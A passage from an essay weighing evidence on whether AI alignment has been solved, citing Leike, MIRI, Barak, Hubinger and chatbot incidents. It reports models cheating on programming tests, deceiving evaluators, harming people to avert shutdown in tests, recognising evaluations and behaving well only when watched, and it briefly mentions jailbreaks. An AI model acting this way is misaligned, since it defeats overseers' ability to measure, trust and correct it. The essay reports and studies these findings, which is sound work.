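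OpenAI's best answer was that people had to make an effort to cause these failures. Agarwal told Heaven that many of the worst examples were jailbreaks, which took convoluted prompts, and that the team was not surprised they existed. That is a good defence for an ordinary chatbot, because an offensive reply does little harm if the user spent an hour trying to get it.

The defence doesn't answer Alexander's main point, though. Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its publicity problem by fixing one failure after another, but worried about later systems, for which a single failure could be a disaster, or which might behave well only while people were watching. A falling rate of rude replies is not enough to rule out either risk.

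### The argument in 2025 and 2026

By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and had better evidence for optimism. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes being nervous in early 2025, when models trained with much more reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests and deceived people in evaluations. To measure such behaviour, Anthropic has one AI model put a second in tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that the second model could prevent by harming people, and a third model judges the result. Between May and November 2025, each new Claude model that Leike compared did better on this measure, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too.

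Leike's main lesson is that simple fixes work very well. To stop models from harming people in such situations, Anthropic added some supervised examples, reinforcement learning prompts and data for the reward model. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the measured rate of this behaviour was essentially zero.

A model might score zero because it recognises the test. Anthropic looked for this and found a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice when it was being evaluated. After removing it, the company had a model that was both less aware of tests and better behaved, which is good evidence that the progress did not come mostly from models recognising tests. But Leike could not vouch for other companies' models. Developers also keep training until the failures they can measure disappear, so any clean result is least informative about the failures their tests miss.

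The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, presses this objection in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. It argues that a model's friendly manner is a trained persona that reveals little about how the model will behave in other situations. Among its examples is Grok's antisemitic outburst, which came after xAI had instructed the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. MIRI also cites a 2026 estimate that about 76,000 conversations a day could severely distort a user's sense of reality.

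Grok is a good example for MIRI because xAI plainly did not want that result. It also fits Leike's admission that it would be easy to train an evil version of Claude. A small change can greatly alter a model's behavior, whether or not its developer intended the result. The figure of 76,000 is weaker evidence because MIRI gives no total. If it came from 100 million conversations a day, the rate would be less than one in a thousand. That is still a lot of people, but like a count of Tay's worst tweets, it doesn't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse.

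Other researchers accept that alignment has improved but doubt that it has improved enough. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models had become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Leike notes an exception to the trend in *Alignment is not solved*. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic dealt with before release. Evan Hubinger, who tests alignment methods at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" in an essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

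The most optimistic argument is that developers can learn from their mistakes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job in December 2025, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and still recover. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, once put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 40–50% and later lowered that estimate to 5–8%. The history of chatbots offers some support for the idea that developers can recover from failures. Microsoft replaced Tay with the more restricted Zo, Scatter Lab rebuilt Luda, and OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days.

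But to recover from a mistake, somebody has to notice it and be able to undo it. BlenderBot 3's users reported at most one in 25 of its inappropriate messages, and OpenAI released the GPT-4o update after users had rated it well. No developer can remove the invented references that authors have copied into published papers. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in December 2025 that companies would have to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to the level society accepts from nuclear reactors. For comparison, chat training cut toxic text from the largest Llama 2 model by a factor of roughly 2,500 on a fixed set of prompts.

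Leike, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, expect the hardest problems to come when models are more capable than the people checking them. Feedback training depends on people telling good replies from bad ones, and raters already struggle to do that when a reply contains false citations.
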